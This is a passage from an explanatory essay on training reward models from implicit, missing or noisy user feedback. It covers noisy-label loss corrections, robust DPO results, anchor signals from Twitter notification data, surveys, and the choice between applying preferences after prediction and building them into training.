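Wang and colleagues simulated user feedback in these experiments. They took datasets with explicit ratings, divided the ratings into good and bad, and hid some of the good ones to imitate users who stay silent. According to their description, the chance of feedback depended on whether the reply was good, and they hid labels at random to reach a chosen propensity. Every good reply therefore had the same chance of leaving a record, whatever its subject. The tests show that the method can cope with missing approval, but they leave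 out the difference between factual questions and open conversation that motivates the method. They also violate an assumption in the proof that, once the content is known, liking a reply doesn't affect a user's inclination to give feedback.

The lowest propensity tested was 10 percent, far above the rate at which Meta's users give hearts. ImplicitRM also assumes that copying a reply always means approval, and Wang and colleagues leave accidental clicks to future work. A more serious problem is that users may sincerely approve of a bad reply. In the safety dataset, the simulated users liked whatever the annotators had rated less harmful, but real users sometimes praise a chatbot for answering a request it should have refused. ImplicitRM would treat that praise as correct.

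### Correcting labels that flip

A different approach starts from the error rate. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, show how to change a loss function so that random flips cancel on average. If each label flips with probability p, the corrected loss is

[(1 − p) × loss for the recorded label − p × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2p).

The earlier reward model, which gives reply A a 73 percent chance of winning, has a loss of 0.31 if the label is A and 1.31 if it is B. With p at 0.3, the corrected losses are −0.44 for A and 2.06 for B. If A is the right label, the log records A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.7 × (−0.44) + 0.3 × 2.06 = 0.31, the same as with clean labels.

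The correction doesn't restore the information that the flips destroyed. The two possible losses are now 2.5 points apart instead of 1, so the average is less stable and needs about 2.5², or 6.25, times as many labels, the same increase as under the inverse-square rule. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) gives a matching result for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model. Under certain assumptions about the model and its data, the guaranteed limit on the error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2p) and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs.

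The formula also has a version with separate error rates for positive and negative labels. *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) points out that missing labels are a special case of this version, in which positives can turn into negatives but never the reverse. In 1,000 open conversations with 40 copies and a propensity of 5 percent, each copy counts as 20 satisfied users and cancels 19 of the 960 users who were counted as dissatisfied because they copied nothing. That leaves 800 satisfied users and 960 − 760 = 200 dissatisfied ones, which are the correct numbers.

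The correction may undo only part of the damage even when builders know the flip rate. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares models trained on randomly flipped labels with one trained on clean labels, so a win rate of 50 percent would mean no damage. Ordinary DPO won 45.9 percent of comparisons when 10 percent of labels were flipped, 34.5 percent when 30 percent were flipped, and 40.7 percent on average across the noise levels tested. The corrected loss averaged 45.3 percent, which closes about half of the gap to 50. Another correction that uses the flip rate averaged 36.8 percent, lower than ordinary DPO.

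The paper's own method, which concentrates its corrections on the flipped pairs, had a win rate of 53 to 55 percent, highest with the most flips. Removing the added noise can't by itself make a model better than one trained on clean labels, so the method may have some other benefit, or the "clean" labels may have contained errors too.

Developers seldom know how often labels are flipped in real data, and *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls this the bottleneck of correction methods that rely on the flip rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5 and 20 percent, but that range is for labels from annotators, and clicks may be much noisier.

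An average error rate can also hide the errors that matter most. In the earlier example, 11 percent of all labels were wrong, but 60 percent of the labels on justified refusals were wrong. A correction with p at 0.11 would still train the model against refusing. With p at 0.6 for refusals alone, the divisor becomes negative and the formula reverses the training signal, which is correct because most of those labels are wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore lets the flip probability depend on the prompt and replies. Someone still has to establish the right label in enough cases to tell a flipped preference from an unusual one. If nearly everyone prefers a flattering falsehood, their labels agree and the log contains no sign that they are wrong.

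### Anchoring on a signal people trust

Builders can instead look for one reaction whose meaning is fairly clear and use it to interpret the others. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) tried this on Twitter's notifications about tweets. They used the "See less often" button as their *anchor*, assuming that anyone who pressed it did not value the notification.

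A simplified example shows how an anchor helps. Suppose half of all notifications are unwanted, and users press the button on 1 percent of all notifications and only on unwanted ones. They therefore press it on 2 percent of unwanted notifications. Among notifications where the user watched a video, they press it on only 0.4 percent. If users are equally likely to press it on any unwanted notification, 20 percent of those notifications were unwanted and 80 percent were valued. Builders can thus use a small number of button presses to interpret millions of video views.

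That assumption about equal likelihood gave misleading results at Twitter. People often opened a notification to find out what it was and then pressed "See less often", so opening it seemed to signal dislike. Milli and colleagues fixed this by letting the chance of pressing the button depend on whether the user had clicked or opened the notification. The table shows the estimated probability that a user valued a notification given each behavior, from a starting value of 0.5.

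| Behavior | Without the fix | With the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking on the notification | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Watching a video | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Following a link | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Replying | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Staying more than 12 seconds | 0.245 | 0.948 |

The two versions used the same log, so the difference in their results came entirely from the researchers' theory of how people use the button. The corrected version gave more sensible results, but Milli and colleagues judged it mainly by whether those results matched their expectations. They did not compare the results with a survey or test whether users were happier with notifications chosen this way.

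The fix also needed an estimate of how often people click on notifications they value. The researchers made one by comparing clicks on notifications sent at random with clicks on those chosen by an algorithm, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of the algorithm's. They warn that the method is rough. If the algorithm had learned to attract clicks, its notifications would get more clicks without being more valuable, and this method would wrongly count the extra clicks as a sign of value.

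The high figure for replies is a reason for caution, because Epstein and colleagues later found that replies on the platform hardly matched people's values. One study concerned notifications and the other the main feed, so they measured different things. But someone who replies to argue has little reason to press "See less often", so this anchor can't show whether they would rather not have seen the post.

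Choosing the anchor therefore takes some knowledge of users' habits. Milli and colleagues rejected the "favorite" button because people also used it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation, much as Meta's users give hearts when they say goodbye. They doubt that clicks alone can provide an adequate measure of value, and they recommend that platforms that record only clicks give users better ways to respond.

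A survey can serve as an anchor too. Suppose a company asks 1,000 randomly chosen users in open conversations whether the last reply was good, and all of them answer. About 800 say yes, and about 40 of those have copied the reply. The company can then estimate the propensity at 5 percent, with a standard error of about 0.8 points, and apply that estimate to millions of conversations it didn't ask about. ImplicitRM is meant to work without such an estimate.

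Many people ignore surveys, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. To check, the company can send reminders to a random sample of those who didn't answer and compare any new answers with the earlier ones. It also has to repeat the survey, because a new button or a new kind of user can change how likely users are to give feedback. A survey taken right after the model's reply still can't measure what the user doesn't yet know, such as whether the advice was wrong.

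### Predicting first and applying the objective later

Builders can also leave their objective out of training. They train a model on behavioral data to predict what will happen as accurately as possible, then use a separate rule, based on their objective, to decide what to do about each prediction.

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, tested this on chest X-rays and photographs. Missing a case of pneumonia is much worse than a false alarm, so engineers often make it count more during training, for example 99 times as much. The researchers compared this with ordinary training followed by an adjustment. If the ordinary model gives a probability q of pneumonia, the adjusted score is

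99 × q / (99 × q + 1 − q).

A 5 percent chance of pneumonia becomes a score of 84 percent. This is equivalent to acting on any probability of at least 1 percent.

The researchers ran each comparison five times and scored both models by the weighted loss (lower is better), which they had used to train the weighted model.

| Condition or image given more weight | Weighted training | Adjustment afterwards | Reduction |
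|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration of the lung | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Cat photographs | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple tree photographs | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

Ordinary training with a later adjustment did better every time, even on the other model's own measure. Final decisions improved less. A score for correct classifications rose by 5.8 percent for pneumonia and 2.3 percent for collapsed lungs, but did not change for the other two lung and heart conditions.

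Autor and colleagues explain this by noting that a loss function determines both which answer the model should choose and how much it gains from learning to tell cases apart. Heavy weights can lead to the right choices but weaken learning. If missing pneumonia is weighted 99 times as heavily as a false alarm, the score that minimizes the expected loss is 96 percent for a patient with a 20 percent chance of pneumonia and 99 percent for one with a 50 percent chance. The model therefore gains little from distinguishing these patients, although doing so might help it learn what pneumonia looks like.

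Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, proves a general version for predictions with two possible outcomes. Suppose one group of patients has a 0.5 percent chance of pneumonia, an equally large group has a 3 percent chance, and doctors should act at 1 percent. If training gives both groups the same score of 1.75 percent, no later rule based on that score can separate them. A model that keeps them apart is at least as useful however people weigh false alarms against missed cases, including in ways nobody considered during training.

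The proof's two main conditions are that putting preferences into the loss reduces the value of additional information to the model, and that the two trained models can be ranked by how informative they are. For weighted training, the first condition holds if neither weight is larger than the 1 used in ordinary training. Weights of 1.98 and 0.02 (a ratio of 99 to 1, with an average of 1) violate it, so training with them could in principle make the model more informative. Autor and colleagues' results, which come from two kinds of image data, are therefore separate evidence rather than a direct consequence of the theorem.

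Gans also describes when it is better to build the preferences into the model. The theorem assumes that people use probabilities correctly, but radiologists in one experiment often overruled accurate AI predictions in favor of their own worse judgments. When people misuse probabilities, a cruder model that only recommends an action may help them more. Gans adds that a simple display, such as three levels of risk, could provide the same help without making the underlying model less informative.

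For chatbots, Gans treats reinforcement learning from human feedback as a way of building preferences into the model. This helps if the reward is right and everyone wants the same thing. If some users want warmth and others want short, critical answers, strong training toward one reward makes the other kind of reply rare. The alternative is to generate several replies and use a scorer to choose one for each user. Meta did a limited version of this when it used reactions to help rank candidate replies for fine-tuning. Gans's proof assumes an ideal scorer that finds the best available reply for each objective. Real scorers make mistakes, generating extra replies takes computing power, and searching hard enough for the highest score leads to overoptimization even without further training.

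Predicting each signal separately also makes it easier to correct a bad objective. A company could train one model to predict hearts, another to predict complaints and a third to predict answers to a follow-up survey, then decide how much each should count. If rewarding hearts turned out to encourage misplaced goodbyes, the company could lower their weight without retraining the predictors.

But flaws in the data carry over to the predictors. Even an accurate predictor of copying will give 30 percent for factual questions and 4 percent for open conversation, so the company has to correct for propensity first. The hospital algorithm had a similar limitation, since no threshold on its spending forecasts could have revealed an illness that never led to a bill. The remedy there was a better label. A chatbot company would similarly need to get better labels by checking some replies for accuracy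 or asking some users weeks later whether the advice had helped.
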